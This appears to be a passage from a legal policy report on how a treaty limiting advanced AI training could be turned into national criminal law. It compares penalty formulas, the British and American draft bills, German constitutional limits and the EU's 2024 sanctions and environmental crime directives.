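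The delay probably did limited harm, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. An AI treaty's general ban would be a weaker backup. If a national training limit were five years out of date, prosecutors would have to rely on the ban on developing superintelligence, and a breach of that ban is far harder to prove.

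The OPCW found at least four ways in which national laws use the schedules. Some states copy them into a statute, into regulations or administrative directives, or into a national control list, while others refer directly to the treaty's annex. The OPCW's figures don't show which method is fastest, but Canada's experience suggests that updating a copy in a statute can be slow. Canada had reproduced parts of the convention, including the old list, in a schedule to its Act. The House of Commons of Canada (2020) gave a bill to delete the copy its first reading in March 2020, before the change took effect, but the bill lapsed when the session ended. The government tried again in June 2022, according to the Parliament of Canada's record of the bill. In a debate on openparliament.ca (2023), a government spokesman accused the Conservative opposition of twice blocking discussion of it, though this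 is one side's account of the delay.

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024) became law on 20 June 2024, four years after the novichok change took effect. It replaced the copy with a reference to the convention "as amended from time to time", so adding another nerve agent to the convention should no longer require a Canadian bill. Nobody seems to have objected to banning novichoks, so updating national law to match a lower AI limit could easily take longer if the limit cost a large company money.

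The convention has no transition rule for chemicals newly added to its list, so the OPCW's staff had to work one out from rules written for other purposes. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), sites already handling the new chemicals for permitted purposes could continue if their governments filed any missing declarations by 2 October 2020. Governments had to give 180 days' notice before new sites started work. An AI treaty could copy this distinction between existing and new activity but not the 180-day notice period, because a developer could complete the 80-day run in the example twice in that time.

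Drug laws show how governments can create new offences quickly. British ministers can ban a new drug by temporary order for up to a year. Making or selling it becomes a crime at once, but simple possession does not, and the order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within forty days, not counting long recesses. In the United States, the Attorney General has a similar power, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The law in that case required thirty days' public notice and an imminent hazard to public safety. In both systems, the minister who creates the crime belongs to a national government that voters can remove, unlike the Director-General in MIRI's draft.

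Sanctions lists go further. Since 2016 Switzerland has automatically adopted changes to the Security Council's lists, so a Security Council committee can change whom it is illegal to do business with in Switzerland. Courts have objected to unfairness towards the people listed. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze against a Saudi businessman because he had not been given a proper chance to contest it. A training limit applies to everyone and implies no wrongdoing, so it should attract less of this criticism, although an order that singled out one company's training run would attract more.

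An AI treaty should avoid the CITES reservation system. Under CITES, a state that enters a reservation in the 90 days before a change to a species' listing takes effect is treated as a non-party for trade in that species. If a member of an AI treaty could opt out of a lower training limit in the same way, developers would train their models there.

### What a constitution may forbid

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2016) has set limits on dynamic references in criminal law, in a case about kebab meat. In March 2010 a Berlin producer's cold store held 60 kilograms of unlabelled fresh beef and another 106 kilograms that was mislabelled. A local court fined him €25,000. The appeal court thought the offence itself was unconstitutional and referred the question to the BVerfG.

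Germany's Beef Labelling Act set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking European labelling rules, but only if a ministerial regulation classed the breach as a crime. The ministry could choose whichever breaches it thought necessary to punish. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the offence down because Parliament had left that choice to the ministry, so nobody could tell from the Act which conduct was criminal.

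The court allowed references in principle. Parliament may adopt another body's rule as it stands on the day of the vote, if readers can tell which rule it means and can find it in an official publication. Adopting future versions gives that body lawmaking power, so the court examines it more strictly. The court accepted that international obligations can make fast regulation necessary. But officials may only fill in the details of a crime, not decide what is criminal, and the heavier the sentence, the more precise the law must be.

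The decision worried German business lawyers because many other statutes enforce European rules in a similar way. Bülte (2016), in *Weitreichende Sanktionslücken im Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, asked whether it had opened wide gaps in the criminal law on business. The decision's effect turned out to be less drastic. In a later case on food law, the BVerfG repeated that parliament must make the basic decision about what is criminal, but upheld the offence because the statute itself described the kinds of rule it covered.

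An AI offence could fall on either side of this line. "Whoever conducts research that the technical body has prohibited" resembles the beef offence, and would probably carry a far longer sentence. "Whoever conducts a training run above the limit set under Article IV" has a better chance, since parliament has chosen the act and left only a number to be set. A floor below which the limit could not fall would improve the odds. If parliament agreed in advance to follow the technical body down to 10²³ operations but no further, everyone would know the most that the law could forbid without another vote. With efficiency tripling every year, a limit that started at 10²⁴ and fell at the same rate would reach that floor in a little over two years.

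The BVerfG might strike down even this version in Germany. It treats references to European law like references to German law because the two systems are closely interwoven, but a new AI agency's rules would lack that connection to German law. Other constitutions may be stricter or more relaxed.

### Who decides which research is a crime

Numerical limits are easier to update than definitions of restricted research. Under Article VIII of MIRI's draft, a division of the technical body, with a representative from every member state, would interpret the categories of restricted research and redraw them as the science changed. If national law made all prohibited research a crime, this division, which would include representatives of foreign governments, would decide what a scientist could go to prison for, and in an emergency the Director-General could decide alone.

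Scher and colleagues cite the US National Nuclear Security Administration as a precedent. The agency decides day to day exactly what counts as secret nuclear data. But Congress defined that category in a statute, and the officials who apply it are American. "Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems" is a much broader subject, and far more people work on it.

Publishing the list of prohibited research would help, and the legality principle probably requires it. But a precise list would reveal which ideas the experts consider most promising, and a vague one would leave scientists unsure what is prohibited. For large training runs, the draft avoids this problem with a whitelist of approved techniques, which shows developers what is safe without revealing what is dangerous. A whitelist would be far too restrictive for research in general, since new ideas would not be on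 it.

Researchers could also ask the division for a ruling before they start, but the draft sets no deadline for its answer and doesn't say that an answer protects anyone from prosecution. Under American law on foreign bribery, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which must reply within thirty days, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal. An AI version would be harder to use, because the researcher would have to disclose an unpublished idea to a body with representatives from rival states. A national regulator could take the question first and pass on only what the division needed to know.

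Notice periods are fair to scientists but risky for everyone else. A team that learns its work will be illegal in sixty days can publish it before then, and nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is on the internet. It therefore works better to delay the criminal penalty than to delay the restriction itself.

Administrative penalties could be used until parliament acts. When the technical body changed a research boundary, the national regulator could immediately order projects to pause and fine any that continued. Prison would become possible only once parliament had approved the new boundary. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) left open whether regulatory offences may be defined less precisely than crimes, but it saw a reason to allow this, since a regulatory penalty does not carry the same moral condemnation.

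A determined team could pay the fine and continue. Parliament could prevent this by enacting, at the outset, the offence of defying an order to stop, which the strong version of the treaty clause includes. This offence contains no technical limit, so it never goes out of date, and the accused will have received the order in person. The technical body's pauses can cover whole classes of training runs. If national regulators could turn these pauses into binding orders, and issue similar orders for research, the Director-General would rarely need to change the criminal law overnight.

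## Setting the level of punishment

Under ControlAI's draft bill for Britain, someone who defies an official order to stop an AI project could get two years in prison, while someone who recklessly risks creating superintelligence could get life. The American bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar sets a maximum of 20 years. A treaty that requires countries to make such acts crimes also has to address how severe the penalties should be, and most treaties do so with a short phrase such as "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This wording lets negotiators avoid arguing about numbers, but it also lets countries punish the same conduct very differently.

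### The British fine

Under section 17 of ControlAI's draft, an individual who develops, deploys or operates superintelligence faces up to life imprisonment. An organisation faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

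A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore have to pay £1 billion. Its average daily turnover is £27.4 million, so each further day could cost it about £1.37 million. If a company's turnover is below £180 million, 10 percent of it is less than £18 million, so the fixed figure applies.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum daily fine | Daily fines over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
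| None | £18 million | None | None |
| £50 million | £18 million | £6,800 | £685,000 |
| £180 million | £18 million | £24,700 | £2.5 million |
| £1 billion | £100 million | £137,000 | £13.7 million |
| £10 billion | £1 billion | £1.37 million | £137 million |

The daily fine is too small to stop a developer in a hurry. A hundred more days of work would add less than 14 percent to the largest company's total fine. Section 10 might allow much larger fines, because it treats each day of a continuing activity as a new offence, so ten days could bring ten fines of £1 billion. But that reading would make the daily fine pointless, so a court would probably reject it.

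The bigger problem, as with the EU's fines, is that the maximum is too low for start-ups. A company with £5 billion from investors and no sales would pay at most £18 million, or 0.36 percent of that money, and no daily fine. Using the previous year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. If sales rise from £1 billion to £4 billion in the year of the offence, the maximum is £100 million instead of £400 million. Parliament could fix both problems by adding a third way to calculate the maximum, such as five times what the company spent on the illegal project.

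Ordinary English law would be harsher on the start-up than the draft's capped fine, because the Crown Court can usually impose an unlimited one. The draft sets no limit on the fine for hiding records, so the start-up could pay more for destroying its training logs than for trying to build superintelligence. The draft's figures may come from the Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine internet companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. A cap makes more sense there because Ofcom imposes those fines without a criminal conviction.

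After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and relevant data, code and hardware, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them. For a company that hoped to sell the model, this could be a heavier penalty than the fine. But forfeiture covers only items connected with "an ASI system" (a superintelligent one), while the main offence also covers making an ordinary AI better at hacking. A company convicted of that could argue that it is entitled to keep the model.

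### The American "corporate death penalty"

Sanders and Casar proposed in their summary that companies "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, explains this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

Dissolution would deter the start-up with no sales far more than an £18 million fine. But prosecutors may be reluctant to use a penalty this drastic. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after it shredded documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, collapsed. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The firm's collapse is one reason American prosecutors often settle with large companies instead of seeking a conviction.

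Dissolving Google to punish the work of one laboratory would also close a search engine and an email service that billions of people use. The bill already allows a narrower penalty. Stan reports that, after the initial pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the new federal department. Cancelling that charter would end the company's AI work but not the rest of its business.

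For individuals, the bill allows up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to Cappelletti.

### Penalties that reflect "grave nature"

The UN drug trafficking convention of 1988 requires sanctions that take into account the "grave nature" of the offences, and lists imprisonment, fines and confiscation as examples. The nuclear material convention uses almost the same words. The phrase "grave nature" goes back at least to a 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats. A 1970 hijacking convention simply required "severe penalties".

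A country complies if it treats the crime as serious by its own standards, but those standards vary widely. Trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin is punishable by death in Singapore, while importing any amount carries a normal maximum of 12 years in the Netherlands. Both countries are parties to the drug convention. If an AI treaty used the same formula, a life sentence or a 20-year sentence would easily satisfy it, and an eight-year sentence probably would too.

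### "Effective, proportionate and dissuasive"

This formula comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Greece* (1989), usually called the Greek maize case. In 1986 a company shipped Yugoslav maize from Greece to Belgium as Greek produce, and nobody had paid the import levy owed to the European Community. The European Commission believed Greek officials had helped hide the fraud, but Greece took no criminal or disciplinary action against those responsible.

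European law set no penalty for this sort of fraud, and the court left the choice to each member state. But the state had to punish breaches of Community law in much the same way as "infringements of national law of a similar nature and importance", and the penalty had to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in any event. The authorities also had to pursue such breaches as diligently as comparable national ones.

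In a 2004 opinion for the court, Advocate General Juliane Kokott explained the three adjectives. A penalty is effective if the rules don't make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to impose. Whether it is dissuasive depends on how likely punishment is, as well as on the amount. A proportionate penalty is suited to its purpose and goes no further than necessary. Proportionality therefore limits how harsh a penalty can be, as the court had already held in another Greek case, *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (1992), about rules on travellers' belongings.

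The prison terms in both bills probably meet this standard, because a judge can pass a shorter sentence for a less serious breach. The corporate penalties are more doubtful. An £18 million fine would not dissuade the start-up with £5 billion. Dissolution would dissuade it, but would be disproportionate if every breach led to it automatically, and might be ineffective if prosecutors were afraid to seek it.

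The formula constrains governments in Europe because the Commission can take them to a court that can rule against them, as it did against Greece. Under an AI treaty without such a court, each government would largely decide for itself whether its penalties were dissuasive.

### Severe enough, wherever the breach occurs

Article 4 of MARPOL, the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), requires penalties to be "adequate in severity to discourage violations" and "equally severe irrespective of where the violations occur".

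The clause refers to the penalties under the law of "a Party", so it most naturally means that each country must punish breaches equally under its own law, not that all countries must have the same penalties. Without the clause, a government might punish a ship heavily for dumping oil on the country's own beaches and lightly for dumping it in mid-ocean.

When an MP asked how Britain had met this obligation, a transport minister replied that breaking the oil rules could bring fines of up to £1,000 or £50,000, depending on the offence (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 December 1986 vol 107 c129W* (1986)). A £50,000 fine might not discourage the owner of a large tanker. Penalties in the United States have risen sharply, according to the law firm Vedder Price. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in a US case that began when one of its ships dumped oily waste off the coast of England.

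A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop a government from punishing illegal training at home while treating its own companies leniently when they train abroad. ControlAI's draft would not meet this rule because it does not punish activities wholly outside the United Kingdom. The sponsors' summary of the American bill contains no lower penalty for work abroad. Both bills would probably meet the rule's severity requirement for individuals, since the prospect of 20 years in prison would be enough to deter most engineers.

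### Comparable with a similar crime at home

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, chose a more concrete standard. Article 3 of its *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires each country's penalties for bribing foreign officials to be "comparable to" those for bribing its own. It also requires confiscation of the bribe and the proceeds, or a financial penalty of similar effect.

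The comparison gives critics a definite way to show that a country is falling short. If a country allows ten years in prison for bribing its own tax inspector but only a fine for bribing a foreign one, it is plainly not complying. Smaller differences can persist, however. American law allows up to 15 years for bribing a federal official and five for bribing a foreign one, although the United States has belonged to the convention from the start.

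The convention's preamble calls "equivalence" among the parties' measures an essential object. But a rule that ties each country's penalty to its own domestic law can produce equivalence only if domestic penalties were already similar. A country with light penalties may keep them, as long as they are equally light for both kinds of bribery.

Illegal AI training has no obvious equivalent in domestic law. Sanders and Casar say their bill's 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, does carry a similar maximum. But under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who unlawfully helps to develop an atomic weapon faces a minimum of 25 years, and possibly life. The bill's penalty is closer to the 20-year maximum for violating American export controls, which cover advanced AI chips.

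ControlAI's draft matches Britain's maximum penalty for developing a nuclear weapon, which is life imprisonment. The American bill's penalties would satisfy this formula if compared with those for breaking export controls, but not if compared with those in the Atomic Energy Act. Treaty drafters who use the formula should therefore name the crime to compare with. Nuclear weapons offences would be a suitable comparison for a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence, but too severe for an unlicensed training run just above the limit.

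For confiscation, the OECD's official commentaries define the proceeds of bribery as the profits or other benefits that the briber obtains. An AI treaty should state that the proceeds of illegal training include the model. It should also require the destruction of copies, because a government that confiscated a dangerous model might otherwise be tempted to use it.

### A sentence long enough to trigger cooperation

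The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime of 2000 defines a "serious crime" as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The new UN cybercrime convention uses the same definition, according to the Council of Europe's comparison of the cybercrime treaties. This threshold determines which crimes qualify for international help, but doesn't oblige any country to have a four-year sentence.

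Under the organised crime convention, that help includes extradition and legal assistance if the crime crosses borders and involves an organised criminal group. Three or more people who work together over time to commit serious crimes for financial gain can qualify as such a group. The managers of a company set up to train illegal models could also qualify. The cybercrime convention covers the sharing of electronic evidence, such as training logs.

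The main offences in both bills carry maximum sentences far above the threshold, but some of the offences most useful to inspectors fall below it. In ControlAI's draft, hiding information, obstructing an inspector and ignoring a suspension notice or emergency direction each carry a maximum of two years in prison. Many ordinary extradition treaties require only that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least one year, so a suspect might still be extraditable, but Britain could not rely on these UN conventions for help with the case.

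American law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. An executive who deleted training logs to mislead inspectors could therefore face up to 20 years in San Francisco but only two in London, unless British prosecutors could charge perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life. Parliament could raise the British maximum from two years to five without requiring judges to pass longer sentences.

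### How little the formulas align

Suppose a third country joins the treaty and passes a much weaker law, with maximum penalties of four years in prison for individuals and a £2 million fine for companies.

| Formula | British draft | American bill | Four years and £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects grave nature | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Effective, proportionate and dissuasive | Doubtful for start-ups | Doubtful if dissolution is automatic | Not for large companies |
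| Severe enough, wherever the breach occurs | Not for work wholly abroad | Probably | Arguably, for individuals |
| Comparable with a similar crime at home | Yes, with nuclear weapons | With export controls, but not nuclear weapons | Depends on its other laws |
| Four-year threshold | Main offences only | Yes, for the main offences | Yes |

The only formulas that both bills clearly satisfy are the grave nature formula and, for their main offences, the four-year threshold. The third country could claim to satisfy them too. Under a treaty using either formula, the three countries could therefore have maximum sentences of four years, 20 years and life, and corporate penalties ranging from £2 million to dissolution, without any of them clearly being in breach.

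This is tolerable if the aim is only to make cooperation possible, but the formulas are too weak to stop developers from moving to the most lenient country. To do that, the treaty needs to set penalty levels in numbers. The European Union has begun to do this in its own criminal legislation by setting the lowest maximum sentence that a member state may have.

### Equal maximum sentences, unequal punishment

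Even if every country agreed on a 20-year maximum, offenders would serve very different terms. Suppose courts in one country typically impose 12 years for illegal training and prisoners serve 85 percent of that, or 10.2 years. In another country, the typical sentence is six years, a guilty plea reduces it to four, and prisoners leave after half, so they serve two. If the first country convicts half of its offenders and the second a tenth, the average time served by all offenders, including those never convicted, is 5.1 years in the first and about ten weeks in the second.

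These figures are invented, but legal systems do differ in this way. Judges generally reserve the maximum for the worst cases and decide for themselves what a normal case deserves. ControlAI's draft gives them some guidance by requiring courts, when sentencing for the main offences, to consider the offender's role and seniority, any precautions taken and any cooperation with the authorities. A chief executive should therefore get a longer sentence than a junior engineer. But the draft has no starting point in years, so two judges could follow this guidance and still give sentences ten years apart.

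Rules on early release widen the gap. The United States abolished parole for new federal crimes in 1987. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence through good conduct, and up to another year off by taking part in prison programmes. In England, most prisoners serving fixed terms leave at the halfway point or earlier. German courts can release a prisoner on probation after two-thirds of a fixed sentence, and can consider release from a life sentence after 15 years.

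Plea bargaining can affect a sentence more than any of these rules. Well over 90 percent of federal convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors can offer to drop charges or recommend leniency in return. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to trial and received 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, pleaded guilty, testified against him and received two years. Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, both senior engineers, also pleaded guilty and testified, and received no prison time. English courts normally reduce a sentence by no more than a third for a guilty plea, although they can reduce it further for someone who helps to convict others.

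Such bargains may be justified in AI cases, where the best witnesses are likely to be engineers who took part. ControlAI's draft encourages them to come forward by requiring ministers to reduce the liability of people who give useful information about someone else's offence, if they do so before becoming suspects themselves. A treaty that fixed a high *minimum* sentence could make it harder to persuade such witnesses, because prosecutors would have less to offer.

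Companies often negotiate a settlement instead of going to trial. Two countries with the same maximum fine can therefore punish a company very differently if one settles for a modest payment and the other insists on a conviction. In 2021 the OECD added sections on sanctions and on such settlements to its anti-bribery recommendation.

According to EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation, only a fraction of ship pollution offenders face justice, because authorities often detect discharges too late or lack the evidence to convict. When they do convict, many states impose rather light penalties, sometimes only on the ship's master, who may have been following the owner's instructions. Szepes, in a law review article on MARPOL, adds that more than one country can usually act against a suspected violation, but governments tend to leave it to others, partly because of the cost. An AI training run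 spread across three countries could easily go unpunished for the same reason.

Governments may also protect an offender they find useful. To prevent this, Article 5 of the OECD's bribery convention forbids investigators and prosecutors to consider national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the company. Britain's Serious Fraud Office nevertheless dropped its investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia in 2006, after the Saudi government threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 2008 because the threat had put British lives at risk.

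Governments would be even more tempted to spare an AI company for reasons of national security, particularly if it supplied the army. An AI treaty should copy Article 5 and add that a company's value to national defence is no reason to drop a case. Governments would not always obey, but they would find it harder to justify a dropped case to the other parties.

A head of state can also cancel a punishment afterwards. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to an American money-laundering compliance offence. He served four months of a possible ten years, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

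At the other extreme, some countries could impose the death penalty, which none of the five formulas expressly forbids. China's criminal code allows it for some of the gravest crimes against national security, and a government that saw superintelligence as a threat to the state might treat illegal AI work the same way. Portugal's constitution forbids even life imprisonment, and its criminal code generally limits prison sentences to 25 years. A common maximum would have to be low enough for Portugal, and China would still be free to go above it.

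The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits the death penalty to "the most serious crimes", which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as intentional killing. An unlicensed training run that harmed nobody would not qualify, but the Covenant does not bind China, which is not a party to it. The AI treaty could exclude the death penalty for its own offences. Countries that retain capital punishment might object on principle, but keeping it for these offences would stop most European governments from handing over suspects.

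## Minimum penalties in practice: European Union rules on sanctions and environmental crime

The European Union has gone further than any other group of countries in using specific figures to align criminal penalties. In April 2024 it adopted two directives, one on breaches of EU sanctions and one on environmental crime. A directive requires member states to change their own laws by a deadline. Both directives set "minimum maximum penalties", meaning the lowest maximum sentence that national law may set for an offence. If a directive sets this at five years, the maximum in national law must be five years or more, but judges can still pass a much shorter sentence.

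The EU can pass laws that bind governments that voted against them, and its Court of Justice can fine a member state that fails to implement them. An AI treaty would lack both powers. The directives are a good guide to how negotiators could write penalty rules, but states would probably comply less well with a treaty than EU members do with the directives.

### How the EU gained power over penalties

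In the early 2000s the EU made laws in two ways. On subjects such as the environment and transport, it acted as the European Community. The Commission proposed laws, the European Parliament took part, and governments could often outvote one another. On policing and criminal justice, governments acted through the Council of the European Union, and each had a veto. Environmental crime belonged to both areas, and the Commission and the Council went to court over it twice.

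In January 2003 the Council used the veto system to adopt a "framework decision" that required member states to criminalise seven kinds of conduct, such as illegally disposing of waste in a way likely to kill someone. The Commission asked the court to annul it, and eleven governments joined the case on the Council's side. Most of them argued that criminal law was so important to national sovereignty that states could not have given the Community power over it by implication.

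The Court of Justice (2005) sided with the Commission. It accepted that criminal law was generally outside the Community's powers, but held that the Community could require criminal penalties where they were essential for combating serious environmental offences. The framework decision had left the choice of penalties to the member states, so the court did not have to decide whether the Community could choose them itself. Two months later, the Commission wrote in its *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2005) that the judgment "removes any doubts" about the division of powers over criminal law.

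In July 2005 the Council adopted another framework decision, on pollution from ships, which required a maximum prison term of at least five years for the worst deliberate offences. The Court of Justice (2007) annulled this decision too, although 19 member states supported the Council. The court confirmed that the Community could require criminal penalties, but ruled that it could not set their type or level.

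The Community could therefore order a state to make serious pollution a crime, but could not dictate how long the prison sentence should be. Its 2008 directive on environmental crime required only "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, the formula from the Greek maize case.

Since December 2009, Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has allowed Parliament and the Council to set minimum rules on both offences and penalties for a list of serious cross-border crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking and computer crime. The Council can add to the list if every government agrees and Parliament consents. The EU can also set such rules in any field where it has already harmonised national laws, if criminal law is essential to enforcing its policy there. The environmental directive relies on this power. Breaches of sanctions were not on the list, so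 the Council added them in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Article 83 also contains an emergency brake. A government that thinks a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can suspend the draft and refer it to the heads of government. If they can't agree, nine or more states can go ahead without the others.

Even with these powers, the EU doesn't have one set of rules for all 27 members. Denmark has a general opt-out from EU criminal law, so neither directive binds it. Ireland can choose case by case, and it joined the sanctions directive but not the environmental one.

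### Penalties for breaching sanctions

EU sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and companies, ban some of them from travelling and restrict trade with certain countries. The EU decides on the sanctions, but national authorities punish people who break them, and before 2024 the punishments varied widely from one member state to another.

When the Commission proposed the directive in December 2022, it reported that breaching sanctions was always a crime in 12 member states, could be either a crime or an administrative offence in 13, and was only an administrative offence in two. The maximum prison sentence was between two and five years in 14 states, and between eight and 12 years in eight. The maximum fine for a company ranged from €133,000 to €37.5 million. These differences gave exporters who wanted to sell banned goods to Russia a reason to do so from a lenient country.

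*Directive (EU) 2024/1226 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists nine kinds of conduct that states must make criminal when intentional. The required maximum sentence depends on the conduct and usually on how much money is involved.

| Conduct | Lowest maximum sentence allowed | Value at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report frozen or freezable assets | 1 year | €100,000 |
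| Helping a banned person enter or cross the EU | 3 years | Any |
| Giving a listed person money, failing to freeze their assets or hiding those assets | 5 years | €100,000 |
| Forbidden trade, services or deals with foreign state bodies, or breaking the conditions of a permit | 5 years | €100,000 |
| Forbidden trade in military goods or listed dual-use goods | 5 years | Any |

Dual-use goods are items with both civilian and military uses, such as some electronics. Most of the offences must still carry a possible prison sentence when they involve less than €100,000, but each state can choose its length. States need not treat most breaches involving less than €10,000 as crimes. Read literally, the directive lets a state exempt a €9,000 sale of weapon parts from criminal law, but if the state makes the sale a crime, the maximum prison sentence must be at least five years.

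Linked sales by the same person count together, so smugglers can't avoid these thresholds just by splitting up a deal. Twelve such sales of €9,000 each total €108,000, and the five-year rule applies.

For trade in military and dual-use goods, states must also punish serious negligence. An exporter who ignores obvious signs that a Turkish customer is reselling to Russia could be guilty without intending to break the law. The directive leaves the definition of serious negligence to national law, interpreted in light of the Court of Justice's rulings.

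The exemptions are fairly narrow. States need not treat humanitarian aid as a crime if it follows the usual principles of impartiality and independence. Lawyers don't have to report what a client tells them while defending the client or advising on the client's legal position. This protection ends if the lawyer knows the client wants the advice in order to break sanctions.

The rules on company fines are weaker than they look because each state can choose between two ways of setting the maximum fine. For the more serious offences, the maximum must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or at least €40 million. For reporting offences, the figures are 1 percent or €8 million. The two methods give the same amount at a turnover of €800 million. For a more serious offence, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €1 billion in a state that uses the percentage but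 only €40 million in a state that uses the fixed amount, and both states would be complying with the rules.

The European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on the violation of EU sanctions* traces the choice of a fixed amount to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final agreement kept the Council's version of the fines. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models by using the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover.

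Courts in each state may also have other penalties available, such as withdrawing permits, closing premises or winding up the company. Winding up is optional, which avoids the main problem with an automatic "corporate death penalty".

### Penalties for environmental crime

The 2008 directive on environmental crime had little effect in practice. The Commission's 2020 evaluation found that successful investigations and convictions remained very rare, that sentences were too light to deter offenders and that countries did not cooperate systematically. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* (Pereira, 2024) notes that critics also blamed the directive's lack of detailed rules on penalties.

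The lack of set penalty levels can explain only part of this failure. A higher maximum sentence doesn't help police find buried waste, and courts were often passing sentences well below the existing maximum. The recitals of the new directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1203*, call for better detection, investigation and prosecution as well as stronger penalties.

*Directive (EU) 2024/1203 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaced the old text and raised the number of basic offences from nine to 20. The maximum sentence it requires depends mainly on the harm caused.

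| Offence | Lowest maximum sentence allowed |
|---|---|
| Intentional offence that causes a death | 10 years |
| Intentional offence that destroys a large or valuable ecosystem, or does it widespread and lasting damage | 8 years |
| Seriously negligent offence that causes a death | 5 years |
| Most other intentional offences, such as illegal waste shipments | 5 years |
| Intentional offences involving protected wildlife, habitats, invasive species or the taking of water | 3 years |

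For companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million for most offences, and 3 percent or €24 million for those in the last row. States again choose between the percentage and the fixed amount.

UNEP's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203 on the protection of the environment through criminal law* (2024) explains that, to be a crime, conduct must be unlawful as well as intentional or seriously negligent. A permit normally makes the conduct lawful, but not if the holder obtained it by fraud, corruption or coercion, or if the permit plainly breaks the substantive rules. An AI treaty should copy these exceptions. Otherwise a developer could lie about its safety measures to get a licence and then use the licence as a complete defence.

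Grading sentences by harm would work less well for a training limit, which is meant to stop a run before anyone gets hurt. The sanctions directive is a better model because it grades offences by type and by value in euros, which investigators can establish before any harm occurs. For AI, the measure could be the number of operations or chips.

### Missed deadlines

Most member states failed to implement either directive on time.

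| | Sanctions directive | Environmental crime directive |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 20 May 2025 | 21 May 2026 |
| States not bound | Denmark | Denmark, Ireland |
| States that avoided proceedings | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Bulgaria, Italy |
| States that received a formal letter | The other 18 | The other 23 |

When a state misses a deadline, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice and then, if the answer is inadequate, a "reasoned opinion". After that it can take the state to the Court of Justice and ask for a financial penalty.

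The Commission opened proceedings over the sanctions directive on 24 July 2025, according to *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive* (Wahl, 2025). By mid-June 2026 it had closed six of the 18 cases, including Germany's, according to *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (O'Kane, 2026). Another nine were still open, although Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta had passed laws by then. The other three cases are presumably those against Spain, France and Austria, which received reasoned opinions in the *June infringements package* (European Commission, 2026). These states had two months to respond, so the Commission has been free to take them to court since August.

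The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists the 23 states that were sent letters about environmental crime in July 2026. Only two of the 25 states that the directive binds had reported a complete law.

These figures make the delays look worse than they are. A state counts as late even if it has reported part of the necessary law, and many of the late states already punished the conduct in some form. In July 2024, for example, long before Germany had implemented the sanctions directive, a court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months in prison for supplying Russia with electronic parts used in military drones. States are also late with directives outside criminal law. In the same round of letters, the Commission wrote to all 27 member states about a directive on the energy performance of buildings.

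Still, France and Spain were both more than a year late with the sanctions directive, even though they are large countries with capable civil services, the directive was a wartime priority, and they faced the threat of fines. If an AI treaty gave governments twelve months to pass criminal laws and nobody could fine them for being late, many would probably miss the deadline.

A state can also pass a defective law by the deadline. In June 2026 the Commission sent letters to Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden because it considered that they had incorrectly implemented a 2018 directive on money laundering, including its rules on penalties. The deadline for implementing it was December 2020.

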